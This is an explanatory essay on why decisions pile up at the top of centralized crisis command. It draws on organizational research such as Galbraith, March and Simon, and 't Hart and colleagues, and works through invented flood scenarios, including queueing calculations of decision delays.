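# Information overload and bottlenecks at the top of centralized crisis command

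## What is the top of a crisis command, and why do decisions move up to it?

Centralized crisis command means running an emergency response from a single centre. People at the scene send reports upward, a few senior officials decide whatever those below them cannot settle, and they send their decisions back down. Governments use it for floods, epidemics, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents, and armed forces and large companies have their own versions. The people at the top have to take in news from many others and act on it in very little time.

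Boin and 't Hart's *The Crisis Approach* defines a crisis as an urgent threat to a community's core values or life-sustaining functions, which people must deal with under uncertainty. Leaders have to make urgent decisions while essential information about causes and consequences is still missing, and they want reports most when the reports are poorest.

The *apex* is the person or small group at the top of a crisis organization, to whom others send reports and unresolved decisions. An *emergency operations centre* is a room away from the scene where a government gathers reports and coordinates resources. Its staff try to give the apex *situational awareness*, an accurate and current understanding of what is happening and what it implies. Many of the decisions that reach the apex are *exceptions*, cases that no existing rule or plan covers.

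### The path of one report

Britain's written procedures are unusually explicit about how decisions move up. *The Amber Book* (2025), the Cabinet Office's crisis manual, describes three tiers. Local responders handle an emergency alone if they can. A lead government department steps in when responders need national leadership or support. For the most serious crises, the Cabinet Office coordinates the whole of central government through COBR, the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Under the governing principle of subsidiarity, officials should take decisions at the lowest appropriate level and coordinate at the highest necessary one.

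Suppose that a river is rising, and at ten past two a fire crew finds water close to the switchgear of an electricity substation. The crew needs high-volume pumps, and a neighbouring county has already asked for the same ones. (The case and its timings are invented.)

The crew's first message follows a fixed list called METHANE, which covers the location, type of incident, hazards, access, casualties and emergency services needed. *Early stages of an incident & M/Ethane*, from JESIP, the British emergency services' joint doctrine, recommends the list because the first responders are under pressure and short of facts and resources. A common format lets a control room compare messages from different services. But information that doesn't fit a heading tends to be left out, such as the crew leader's hunch that a wall upstream is about to give way.

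Local staff then fold the message into a *situation report*, a scheduled summary of the crisis for senior officials. A template from Crawley Borough Council has spaces for a red, amber or green rating, an overview, a summary of the response, an outlook and the resources needed. Its guidance notes list the local strategic group as the main audience and the ministry's emergency room and COBR as additional readers, so national officials work from a document written mostly for local leaders. The substation is now one line in a county-wide summary. If the report goes out at four, the news has already been delayed by nearly two hours. A *spot report*, an unscheduled message about a single new development, would avoid the delay, but only if a duty officer recognized that this substation mattered more than the others.

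At national level, staff merge the reports of several counties into what the Cabinet Office calls the Commonly Recognised Information Picture. In *What happens in COBR*, Baugh explains that it covers what has happened, what it means and what is likely to happen next, and that it draws on departments, agencies, local responders, news media and social media. This step adds the most, because nobody in the flooded county could have compared its needs with its neighbour's. But a minister who reads that three substations are at risk may be unable to tell that a crew saw one of them and an analyst inferred the other two from a map.

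COBR does not command operations. Baugh describes the meeting as concentrating on issues that nobody could resolve elsewhere, and the competing claims on the pumps are a fair example. The minister gives the pumps to the first county. COBR's staff then record the decision and send it to the relevant ministers and officials, which *COBR (COBRA)*, from the Institute for Government, lists as one of their functions. The decision passes through the department and the local group to the crew. On the way down, an order gains practical details, such as a route and a delivery time, but loses the reasons behind it. The crew learns that the pumps will arrive at nine, but not that the minister was counting on the switchgear staying dry until midnight, so nobody corrects the minister. If the water reaches the switchgear at half past seven, the decision was sensible but missed its *decision window*, the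 time within which a decision can still change the outcome.

### Four ways the apex can fail

The top of a command is *overloaded* when reports or decisions arrive faster than a person or centre can handle them. If forty substations had been in danger, the minister might never have dealt with this one.

*Latency* is the time between an event and the action that responds to it, including the time spent reporting, waiting and deciding. In the example it came to almost seven hours, most of it waiting. Some latency is unavoidable, but it does damage when it lasts longer than the decision window.

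An *information shortage* exists when the centre lacks facts that people elsewhere have, such as the crew leader's worry about the wall. *Uncertainty absorption* is the loss of doubt and detail when someone passes on conclusions instead of the evidence behind them, as when one sighting and two inferences became three substations at risk. It is harder to spot from above, because a report does arrive and looks complete.

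It matters which of these problems is present, because fixing one often makes another worse. Officials who feel they have too little information tend to demand more frequent reports, which add to the load at the centre and take up the time of people in the field. Summaries reduce the load but leave out uncertainty that was in the original reports. Having staff verify each claim restores some of that uncertainty but delays the report. Direct calls from the field reach the top quickly, but a few dozen of them will overwhelm it. A centre can also be overloaded with calls while hearing nothing from a district where the phone lines are down. Several problems can occur together, as they did at the American national operations centre during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

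### What draws decisions upward

Two papers shape much of the discussion of why authority moves up in a crisis: Charles Hermann's *Some Consequences of Crisis Which Limit the Viability of Organizations* (1963) and *Crisis Decision Making* (1993) by Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin. Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008) reprints both.

Decisions move up partly because of the law. Most countries have legal arrangements that shift crisis powers towards the national government and a few office holders, as Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers (2024) note in *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands*. Under the Dutch Safety Regions Act of 2010, the mayor of a region's largest city directs the response in a crisis. In the United States, a presidential disaster declaration brings in the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

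Scarcity also moves decisions up, even when no statute requires it. When two counties want the same pumps, someone above both has to choose. *Decision Making and Coordinating* (Boin, 't Hart and colleagues, 2016) reports that responsibility typically moves up when a crisis crosses administrative boundaries, or when a local crisis exceeds what local authorities can cope with.

Fear of blame can also send decisions to the top. The Cabinet Office includes external scrutiny, alongside scale and complexity, among the things that can move a crisis to a higher tier. A minister who leaves decisions to others can be attacked for it. In 1985, fighting between football supporters at the Heysel stadium in Brussels set off a panic in which 39 people died. Belgium's interior minister stayed at home and let officials on the spot decide whether to play the match, reasoning that they could judge better, and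 promised to take responsibility for whatever they chose. Press and parliament attacked the minister for indifference. 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin observe that the critics showed little interest in whether the restraint had been useful. Subordinates who fear blame may also pass decisions up. Hermann cites the military sociologist Morris Janowitz, who found that officers in a crisis could more easily claim that a new problem lay outside their jurisdiction and needed orders from above.

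The last reason decisions move up is the belief that one person must see the whole situation, which is sometimes true. After the London bombings of July 2005, stopping public transport stranded passengers and rescuers, but restarting it might have carried more bombs into the city. No station manager could weigh those risks. The belief causes problems, however, when organizations build it into their routines. Many police forces run large operations as a strict hierarchy and tell the lower ranks only what they need to know, so a constable who notices something odd may not realize that it is important.

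### How a crisis weakens the organization that faces it

Hermann was interested in what happens inside an organization once authority has moved. He defined a crisis as an event that threatens high-priority values, leaves little time to respond and takes the organization by surprise. The paper offers fourteen propositions linking a crisis to its consequences.

First, authority contracts, which can mean that decisions move up the hierarchy, that fewer people share in them, or that the same people face more of them. This puts stress on whoever is left in charge, and under stress they use fewer channels of communication, alter the organization's standards and come into conflict with other units. Those units start to withdraw by missing deadlines, losing staff or ceasing to report, which closes more channels and encourages further withdrawal. Leaders in an unfamiliar situation have to proceed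 partly by trial and error, but they have now lost the feedback that would show them their errors.

In the same account, Hermann noted that the claim that organizations use fewer communication channels in a crisis seemed to contradict reports of information overload. Both can happen because, with fewer channels, the organization collects and distributes less information in total, but each remaining channel may carry more than people can handle.

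In August 1914, General Joffre and the French General Staff held to their planned offensive and disregarded field commanders who were trying to warn them of a German envelopment. At Charleroi, the commander of the Fifth Army ordered a withdrawal without telling his superiors, reportedly because they would have disapproved.

Some of the evidence for these claims is quantitative. Dean Pruitt's study of the State Department found that officials consulted fewer people as time pressure rose, and that problems posing more danger to American objectives needed a higher-ranking official's signature. Most of the rest comes from cases such as a wildcat strike, a prison and the patent office, which Hermann offered as illustrations rather than conclusive evidence. Hermann also reported a contrary result from J. T. Lanzetta's experiments, in which small groups argued less as stress increased. Hermann suggested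 one possible explanation, that mild and acute stress have opposite effects.

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a more general mechanism in 1981, the threat-rigidity thesis. *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) restates their definition of a threat as an external event in which people perceive impending harm to their vital interests. Psych Safety's summary, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, describes two effects, which the thesis applies to individuals, groups and organizations. Information processing narrows, as people pay attention to less and use fewer channels. Control also tightens, as influence becomes concentrated among fewer people at higher levels. Together, these effects push people towards the response they have practised most.

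People who cite the thesis often leave out its conditions. If members of a group blame the threat on their own failings, or do not expect to win, the thesis instead predicts that cohesion will drop, dissent will appear and control will loosen. Rigidity is also not always a mistake, since a well-practised response may be right when circumstances have changed only a little. It does harm when they have changed so much that earlier lessons no longer apply, and *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) extends that concern to new or very large emergencies.

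Staw, Sandelands and Dutton based their theory on existing studies and ran no new experiment, though others have since tested parts of it in the laboratory. Many of the studies of individuals they drew on dated from the 1940s and 1950s. The theory has been popular for four decades but remains unsettled. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Old Habits Die Hard* and found that scholars had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and done little to develop it. They write that more work is needed on which kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions.

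### The centralization thesis and its revision

By the early 1990s, most crisis scholars expected governments to centralize decisions heavily in a crisis. 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin pointed out that this "centralization thesis" combined three separate claims: that a small group of executives takes over the decisions, that central government takes over from local government, and that the public and parliament accept stronger leadership with fewer checks. Much of the early evidence came from international confrontations, above all from studies of American presidents and their advisers and the European monarchs of 1914. In such cases, the people at the top do hold most of the authority. When 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin added riots, hostage-takings, accidents and disasters, and looked at field operations as well as cabinet rooms, they found seven other patterns.

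| Pattern | What happens | A case from 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin |
|---|---|---|
| Informal decentralization | People lower down take on decisions without a change in the rules | Dutch police commanders called in reinforcements directly and got formal permission afterwards |
| Formal decentralization | Leaders delegate authority in advance | US presidents authorized some commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack after a crippling strike on Washington |
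| Bureaucratic politics | Agencies bargain and compete, and no single centre decides | The US armed services competed over the plan to rescue hostages in Iran |
| Non-decision | Leaders overlook a choice, leave it to others or choose not to act | Officials at Heysel never considered ending the television broadcast |
| Paralysis | Stress or a rigid chain of command prevents action | Amsterdam's mayor ignored notes about a mob's attack on a newspaper in 1966 |
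| Situational dominance | People on the spot act because events leave no time to ask | East German border guards opened the Berlin Wall under pressure from the crowd |
| Strategic evasion | Leaders insist that the responsibility lies with someone else | The Thatcher government treated the 1984–85 miners' strike as a matter of law and order |

Overload at the top can push decisions back down. In December 1975, South Moluccan militants were holding a train at Wijster, in the Netherlands, and had already killed two hostages when sympathizers seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. Dutch plans called for a strictly national response to terrorism, but the ministers' crisis centre was under such pressure that the mayor of Amsterdam was given a leading role in handling the second siege.

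At Heysel, gendarmes inside the stadium watched the violence build up for about 25 minutes. Their instructions were vague, they could not reach their own commander, and the chain of command did not allow them to contact anyone higher. They had no authority to act without an order from above, and such an order would have come too late.

't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin worked from published case studies, several of them their own and many of them Dutch or Belgian. They picked cases that showed a pattern clearly, and used Heysel for more than one. The cases are enough to refute the idea that crises always centralize authority, but they don't show how often each pattern occurs. The paper offers eight hypotheses about when each pattern is likely, and leaves them for others to test. Where time is short and the organization was already a formal hierarchy, they expect senior officials to try to centralize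 further and field staff to freeze. In looser organizations, they expect leaders to give up control or evade the problem while people at the scene improvise.

Governments have nevertheless continued to concentrate power. Boin and colleagues call this the "centralization reflex", the idea that a crisis is better managed when powers sit at the top. After the attacks of September 2001 and two political killings at home, the Dutch government created a national counterterrorism coordinator. The coordinator's mandate soon expanded to public order, and its organization now houses the national crisis centre. Boin and colleagues found that articles using "crisis" together with "policy" became more common in four Dutch newspapers from 2006, but they found no matching rise in explosions, accidents or attacks. They suspect a loop in which talk of crisis strengthens the executive, which gives an executive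 that wants more power a reason to talk of crisis. They acknowledge that nobody can measure a nation's sense of crisis directly, and they present the causal link as interpretation.

Britain has moved the same way while keeping subsidiarity as its stated principle. The 2025 manual gives the Cabinet Office a leadership role in crises with "whole-of-system implications", as Civil Service World reported in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. An earlier, initially secret government review had argued that crises now unfold faster and therefore need "higher-quality faster-paced central decision making", according to Civil Service World's *'Significant overhaul is needed'*. But it is not obvious that faster crises need central decisions. In the cases that 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin collected, extreme time pressure was one of the main reasons people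 at the scene stopped waiting for the centre.

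## Why does a hierarchy overload when a situation becomes uncertain?

The most widely used explanation of overload at the top comes from research on ordinary firms and government offices. It starts from the fact that senior officials have limited attention, and even useless reports take up some of it.

Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Reading a report therefore takes more time in total than writing it. If an analyst spends twenty minutes writing a flood update and thirty officials each spend ten minutes reading it, the reading takes five hours.

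Simon's example was a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind during busy periods in world affairs. As Caulfield (2018) recounts in *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World*, the ministry replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could cope with the larger volume.

Simon argued that a new computer or staff unit saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An emergency operations centre would save its commander's attention if its analysts read two hundred messages and wrote two pages, but would take up more of it if they forwarded all two hundred with a commentary. Economists still build models around limited attention. *Horizontal or Vertical?* (2026) gives the head of an organization a fixed amount of meeting time and subordinates who each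 observe the situation with some random error. More capable subordinates make smaller errors, but the head still has no more time to hear them.

### Rules, referral and absorbed doubt

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon had already described how organizations conserve attention. Staff handle familiar situations by following routines. For example, when a call comes in about a flooded road, an officer closes it, puts up a diversion and logs the closure without involving anyone senior. When no routine fits, the officer refers the case upward.

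March and Simon also coined the term "uncertainty absorption". Suppose a hydrologist has readings from six gauges along an embankment, one of them probably faulty, and a river forecast with a wide margin of error. The hydrologist tells the director of the response that the embankment will hold until midnight. The director can act on that at once, which is why organizations absorb uncertainty. But the director cannot see that one gauge is probably faulty, and has to accept or reject the judgement mostly on trust. March and Simon concluded that people who absorb uncertainty gain influence over decisions that formally belong to someone else, just as the hydrologist here has almost decided when the evacuation starts.

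*The Information Bottleneck Principle in Corporate Hierarchies* (2022) puts the loss of detail into mathematical form. Let X stand for events in the field, and L₁ and L₂ for what the first and second levels of the hierarchy know about them. If the second level hears about X only through the first, then

I(X; L₂) ≤ I(X; L₁),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. However good the analysts at the second level are, they cannot recover a detail that the first level dropped. In this model, the best that each level can do is to pass on as much relevant information as the level above has the attention to absorb.

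In an uncertain situation, people have to judge what is relevant before they know what will matter. Muddy water seeping from the foot of an embankment may look minor to a district officer until another district reports the same thing, and by then both officers may have left it out of their summaries. A second route that bypasses the officer reduces this risk, and the 2022 model includes such "skip connections", whether formal or informal. Karl Deutsch, who discussed Simon's ideas on the same panel in 1971, argued for a similar remedy. According to Caulfield, he wanted some redundancy and a less hierarchical network, so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate important information. But redundancy also creates duplicates that somebody has to read.

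### How uncertainty multiplies exceptions

Jay Galbraith, an American organization theorist, started from Simon's work on the limits of human thinking in *Organization Design* (1974). He wanted to explain why organizations that do uncertain work are built differently from those that do predictable work. He defined uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. People can plan for what they know in advance, but they have to find out the rest while they work and tell one another about it. The more uncertain the task, the more information decision makers have to exchange during it.

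A hypothetical flood shows how this leads to overload. A county has forty field crews across five districts and one director in the emergency operations centre. Each crew meets five situations an hour that need a decision, for a total of two hundred an hour across the county.

Rules cover the situations planners expected. They also coordinate people who never speak to each other. If every crew marks searched houses the same way, the next crew knows to skip them. Suppose 200 situations arise each hour and the rules cover 98 per cent of them, which leaves four exceptions an hour.

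The crews refer those four upward until they reach someone with authority over everyone involved. A director who needs ten minutes for each can settle six an hour, so the hierarchy is not overloaded.

When exceptions become more frequent, the director can replace detailed orders with goals. For example, the director tells the district leaders to clear all the low-lying streets by six o'clock, instead of telling them which street to empty next. The leaders choose the order and the routes, and contact the director only if they are going to miss the deadline. The goal also lets other people plan. The transport officer books buses for six, and the rest centre prepares for six hundred arrivals by seven.

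Then the river breaks through an embankment that the plan had assumed would hold, and the rules now cover only 90 per cent of situations. Crews still handle those themselves, but the rest, twenty an hour, go to a director who can settle six. The backlog grows by fourteen every hour, though nobody has slowed down. Goals begin to fail as well. A collapsed bridge means that one district cannot clear its streets before eight. The buses, the rest centre and the police cordon all depended on the streets being clear by six, so missing that deadline creates several new exceptions.

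Overload can also spread to parts of the organization that were coping. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (2016) models a hierarchy in which each person's share of errors rises with the number of messages x, according to

f(x) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^((x − a)/b)).

Here a is the load at which someone gets half of the messages wrong, and b sets how abruptly errors rise around that load. If a is 20 messages an hour and b is 4 (invented values), the error rate is about 8 per cent at 10 messages an hour and 27 per cent at 16. These errors add to any already in the orders from above. In the model, one overloaded unit overloads its superiors, who then overload their other subordinates. The model illustrates a mechanism, and its equations are not estimates from real command centres.

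### Galbraith's four strategies

Galbraith identified four ways to deal with overload. An organization can reduce how much information people need to exchange, by holding slack resources or creating self-contained tasks. Or it can increase how much they can exchange, by investing in vertical information systems or building lateral relations.

Suppose the twenty exceptions in the flood fall into four groups. The table shows how many would still reach the director each hour if the county had adopted only one of the strategies. All the figures are invented.

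| Exceptions reaching the director each hour | No change | Slack resources | Self-contained tasks | Vertical information system | Lateral relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crews want the same boat or pump | 9 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Two services disagree about what to do | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| A district will miss a deadline | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A choice affects the whole county | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
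| Total | 20 | 11 | 9 | 20 | 13 |
| Number the director can settle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Slack resources are spare capacity. If the county owns more boats and pumps than it normally needs, two crews rarely want the same one. If the deadline for clearing the streets is eight instead of six, the collapsed bridge may not matter. In those cases there is no exception to handle, because nobody has to choose. But the county pays for equipment that sits idle most of the year, and a later deadline leaves people in danger for longer unless the evacuation also starts earlier. The county must also buy spare boats before the flood, although the director can relax a deadline at any time.

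To create self-contained tasks, the county gives each district its own boats, pumps, medical staff and engineer, along with the authority to use them. A district leader, who may be able to see both crews, now decides which one gets the boat. The county loses the benefits of specialization and scale. It cannot divide its only dive team into five, and one district's boats may sit unused while a neighbouring district runs short. Self-contained districts also don't help with problems that cross their boundaries, such as a breach upstream that raises the water downstream.

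With a vertical information system, the director still handles all twenty exceptions, but faster. A live inventory of pumps and an assistant who sets out the options might cut the time per case from ten minutes to five. The county has to pay for the system and the staff, and crews have to stop work to enter data. Galbraith warned that sending more information more often may overload the decision maker unless the organization also increases its capacity to decide, a risk that the foreign ministry with the new line printers had overlooked.

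Such systems work best with facts that people can count or code, like the number of pumps in a depot. A database can't easily record how unsafe a wall looks or whether the residents of a street will believe an evacuation order. When the important facts are qualitative and ambiguous, Galbraith's reasoning supports letting the people who have those facts make the decision.

Lateral relations do this by letting people settle matters across the organization without going through their superiors. If a fire officer wants a sluice gate open and a water engineer wants it shut, they may agree in five minutes by talking directly, based on what both can see. Galbraith's options ranged from such direct contact through liaison posts and temporary task forces to permanent structures in which some staff answer to two managers. All of them take up managers' time, which in a flood means time away from their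 own crews. Two people may also agree on something that harms a third who isn't there, for instance by opening a gate that floods another district.

In these figures, no single strategy is enough. Combining slack resources with a vertical information system would leave eleven exceptions for a director who can settle twelve, but there would still be long waits whenever several arrived together.

Galbraith added that an organization that adopts none of the four strategies gets slack anyway, in the form of worse performance. Deadlines slip and costs rise until the remaining work fits what the hierarchy can handle. Most of a manufacturer's customers can wait for late goods, but in the flood, the director's backlog means that some decisions come too late, when the water is already in the street.

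### Matching capacity to need

In *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, Tushman and Nadler (1978) proposed that Galbraith's argument applies to more than hierarchies under strain. They traced uncertainty to the task itself, the dependence of one unit on another, and the environment. An organization works best when its capacity to process information matches the need that these create. People decide late or without the facts when capacity is too low, and spend time and money on meetings and systems that the work doesn't require when it is too high. Tushman and Nadler therefore recommended choosing from a set of feasible structures rather than a single best one. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) still draws on this idea to describe effective organizations in general.

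The match is hard to achieve in a crisis because the need changes so fast. In the invented county, it rose from four exceptions an hour to twenty when the embankment broke, and it might fall back to four within a week. A structure built to handle twenty would be wasteful for most of the year.

So far, this section has treated the need for information as a quantity, the number of missing facts or exceptions to settle. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, compared this kind of uncertainty to the game of twenty questions, in which the player knows what to ask and each yes or no brings the answer closer. They argued that managers often face *equivocality* instead, where a situation has several conflicting interpretations and people do not agree on what the question is. New data may then settle nothing, and can even add to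 the confusion.

Suppose water appears in the basements of a district that should be dry. An engineer thinks a drain has failed, a hydrologist suspects the embankment is leaking underneath, and a police officer believes someone has opened a valve. A hundred more depth readings might fit all three explanations. The three have to talk until they agree on what the problem is, and only then will they know which measurements would be useful.

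Daft and Lengel defined the *richness* of communication as its ability to change someone's understanding within a given time. They ranked talking face to face highest, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents, and finally tables of numbers. In a conversation, people find out immediately whether the other person has understood, and they can hear doubt in a tone of voice. A table of numbers offers neither, but it efficiently conveys facts that everybody already knows how to interpret.

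An organization therefore cannot freely swap one remedy for another. Daft and Lengel placed seven remedies on a scale from group meetings, which are best suited to resolving disagreement, to rules, which are best suited to routine facts. A formal information system and a task force can both handle a lot of information, but people won't reach a shared view through the system, and a task force is a poor way to distribute stock levels. A minister whose advisers disagree about the nature of the crisis thus gains little from more frequent situation reports.

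Daft and Lengel expected uncertainty and equivocality to be high together when change is rapid and shocks are unpredictable, which fairly describes most crises. Leaders at the top then need both new data and long conversations, and the conversations are harder to find time for when those leaders are already overloaded.

Daft and Lengel called their scale tentative and noted that nobody had tested it directly, but some earlier findings agree with it. In 1976, Andrew Van de Ven, André Delbecq and Richard Koenig found that people relied less on impersonal rules and more on personal contact and group meetings when their tasks were less routine or depended more on each other's work.

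### How well the theory fits a crisis

Most of the evidence for the information-processing view comes from organizations that had time to adjust. *Uncertainty and Technical Communication Patterns*, for example, examined six research and development groups, two in each of three industries. Staff who saw the world outside their firm as more uncertain also sought more contact with outside sources. This is what the theory predicts, but the sample is small, none of the firms had to reorganize within hours, and people who talk to more outsiders may come to see the world as more uncertain.

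The main quantities are also difficult to measure. A researcher can calculate uncertainty in Galbraith's sense only by knowing how much information a task requires, and in a crisis this usually becomes clear only afterwards. Researchers disagree on how to define uncertainty. James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) tied it to a poor understanding of cause and effect, while the organizational psychologist Karl Weick was concerned with the number of meanings that people can give to a situation. *Coping with Uncertainty* lists these and many other definitions.

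The theory also risks being circular. If falling performance always brings an organization's needs and capacity into balance, then success and failure both fit the theory. A fair test would have to measure load and capacity separately from the result. This may be practical for command centres, because many keep logs that a researcher could use to count the cases referred upward and time how long each one waited.

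A more serious weakness is that the theory barely accounts for politics. In Galbraith's model, people refer a case upward because no rule covers it. Janowitz observed that officers who fear blame also refer cases they could have settled themselves, which adds to the workload at the top without any increase in uncertainty. Others hide cases they ought to refer, as the French commander did at Charleroi, so an absence of referrals may reflect either calm or fear.

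Leaders also ask for information they do not need. Eight to Late (2012) discusses a paper on information as "symbol and signal", in which Martha Feldman and James March pointed out that organizations often collect far more information than they use and then ask for more. In their account, this is partly because gathering information makes a decision maker look careful and competent, whereas the standard view is that people gather it to reduce uncertainty before they choose. A minister who demands hourly reports may want to be seen to be in control, and more slack or delegation in the field would not reduce that demand.

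March and Simon's book has drawn similar complaints. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than five thousand articles that cite it. The book grew out of the industrial world of the 1950s, critics have called it too general, and later scholars have borrowed from it selectively. Its generality also helps explain why it has lasted, since researchers from quite different schools have found ideas in it they could use.

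Some researchers who study crises and turbulent conditions have tried to extend the theory. In *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, a 1986 report for the US Army's behavioural research institute, Huber and colleagues argued that existing theories of organization design applied to fewer and fewer situations. They proposed that organizations in hostile, complex and turbulent surroundings should be designed mainly to help people make decisions.

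The cases that 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin collected fit Galbraith's categories fairly well. Dutch police commanders who called in reinforcements directly were using lateral relations, and the ministers who gave Amsterdam's mayor a leading role in the second siege in 1975 made that siege something close to a self-contained task. But these people improvised under pressure, while Galbraith was advising managers who could plan. At Heysel, nobody improvised in time. If the threat-rigidity thesis is right, this may be common, because people under threat tend to restrict communication and hold on to authority, whereas Galbraith's remedies mostly require them to open new channels or give authority away.

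In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, Weick argued that people often have to act to understand a crisis, and that the same action can make it worse. He objected to the idea that the facts already exist and only need to be collected and sent up. The engineer with the flooded basements could open a sluice gate and see whether the water falls. That might reveal where the water is coming from, but it might also put more pressure on a weak embankment. People who act learn things they could not have reported beforehand, and they change the situation the apex is trying to understand.

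According to the 1986 army report, considerable evidence supported research that treated organizational learning as a matter of structure and information flow, while work on interpretation had produced some theory and very little data. The Academy of Management reports that the US Bureau of Land Management nevertheless uses Weick's ideas in leadership training for wildfire crews, and that Forest Service publications draw on them to understand how crews hold together and how to prevent deaths. A fire crew can watch how a fire responds to its actions, while a distant commander hears about it only after someone has found time to report it.

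## How quickly does a queue at the top grow?

With spare boats and a better information system, the flooded county would still send its director eleven exceptions an hour, and the director could settle twelve. That leaves five spare minutes an hour on average. According to queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, if the exceptions arrive at random, the average one still takes an hour to settle, including about 55 minutes of waiting.

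The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of cases that reach the centre each hour. The service rate, μ, is the average number the centre can settle in an hour if it always has work. Their ratio, λ/μ, is the *utilization*, the share of the time that the centre is busy. In the standard single-server queue, one decision maker takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive independently of each other (a Poisson process), and most need little time while a few need a lot (an exponential distribution). The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is then

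W = 1 / (μ − λ).

Only the gap between the two rates matters, and halving it doubles the time. The table applies the formula to a centre that can make 12 decisions an hour, or one every five minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilization | Average time to a decision | Average number of unsettled cases | Cases that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 | 14% |
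| 11.4 | 95% | 100 minutes | 19 | 55% |
| 15 | over 100% | no steady state | grows by 3 an hour | rises towards 100% |

The waits occur because cases arrive at irregular intervals and take varying amounts of time to settle. If a case arrived exactly every five and a quarter minutes and took exactly five to settle, nobody would wait. When several arrive close together, a queue forms, and the director can clear it only during later lulls. A director who is busy 95 per cent of the time has few lulls, and idle time earlier in the day does not shorten a queue that forms later.

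The queue keeps growing as long as more than 12 cases arrive an hour. After four hours at 15 an hour, about twelve cases are waiting, and a new one waits about an hour. If arrivals then drop to 10 an hour, the director needs roughly six more hours to clear the backlog.

The table gives long-run averages. At 11.4 arrivals an hour, a centre that started with no queue would take days to reach an average wait of 100 minutes, so waits would be shorter in a crisis that lasted one afternoon.

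### Fewer cases, urgent cases and bursts

If field teams settle a third of the cases themselves, arrivals at the centre fall from 15 an hour to 10. The queue no longer grows without limit, and a case takes 30 minutes on average. With 11.4 arrivals an hour to begin with, the same delegation cuts the average time from 100 minutes to about 14. Delegating a modest share of cases therefore helps most when the centre is close to capacity.

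The gain is smaller if the field teams settle only the easy cases, which they probably will. If the third they settle would have taken the director two minutes each, the remaining cases average six and a half minutes instead of five. The director can then settle only about nine an hour, but 10 arrive each hour, so the backlog still grows.

Taking urgent cases first changes who waits but doesn't reduce the total work. Let ρ be the utilization and ρᵤ the part of it due to urgent cases. If the director finishes the current case before taking an urgent one, urgent cases wait an average of ρ / (μ(1 − ρᵤ)) before handling begins. The others wait 1/(1 − ρ) times as long. With 11.4 arrivals an hour, 3 of them urgent, an urgent case takes about 11 minutes, including handling, and the rest take about 132. The average over all cases is still 100 minutes. Even at 15 arrivals an hour, urgent cases would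 take only about 12 minutes, while the backlog of other cases kept growing.

Handling urgent cases first works only while few cases count as urgent. If people in the field learn that marking a case urgent gets a quick answer, and they mark 9 of the 11.4 cases that way, urgent cases take 24 minutes and the others more than six hours. Someone also has to read each case to judge its urgency, and the formula doesn't include that time.

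Bursts lengthen the wait even when the average number of arrivals per hour stays the same. If cases come in groups of k, with the groups arriving at random, the average time a case spends at the centre, including waiting and handling, is (k + 1)/2 times as long. At a centre with 6 arrivals an hour that is idle half the time, groups of five triple this average from 10 minutes to 30. Crises readily produce such groups, for example when one broken embankment floods five streets or when five districts send their reports on the hour.

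### Why queueing can favour a single centre

Although the calculations so far weigh against centralization, merging offices can also shorten delays. Suppose two district offices can each settle 6 cases an hour and each receives 5. The average case takes an hour, including the wait. If they merge into one office that can settle 12 and receives 10, the average falls to 30 minutes, because nobody sits idle in one district while cases pile up in the other.

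The argument assumes that a merged office works as fast as its parts did together, which Lederer doubts in *Economics of Information Processing in Operations Organizations*. Lederer applies the single-server formula to every tier of a hierarchy and adds up the delays, but also assumes that a department slows down as it gains subordinates, because switching between different kinds of work takes effort. Without that assumption, the cheapest design would be one enormous office. In the county, a slowdown of about 8 per cent, from 12 cases an hour to 11, would make the merged office no faster than the two separate offices.

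In Lederer's cheapest design, managers are less busy the higher they rank. This is because extra capacity at the top speeds up everything that passes through, while extra capacity lower down has to be divided among many departments. The result could reverse if senior staff cost much more than junior staff. Lederer's departments can also hire, but a crisis command cannot appoint a second prime minister, so the top may well be the busiest part of the organization, although by Lederer's reasoning it should have the most free time.

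*Queues and Hierarchies* (2001) points out that using tiers, with less skilled staff handling most tasks, may save money but lengthen the delay for tasks that must climb through several layers. If speed matters more than savings, a flatter organization may be better. Patacconi (2009), in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, found that hierarchies tend to flatten as urgency rises, provided that specialization brings substantial gains. Lederer's hierarchy also shrinks when delay becomes more expensive.

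### Counting messages and counting decisions

*A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (Malone, 1986) compares ways of assigning tasks by three kinds of cost: doing the work, coordinating it, and coping when someone fails. Its examples come from car manufacturing, but the comparison applies easily to assigning forty boats to five flooded districts.

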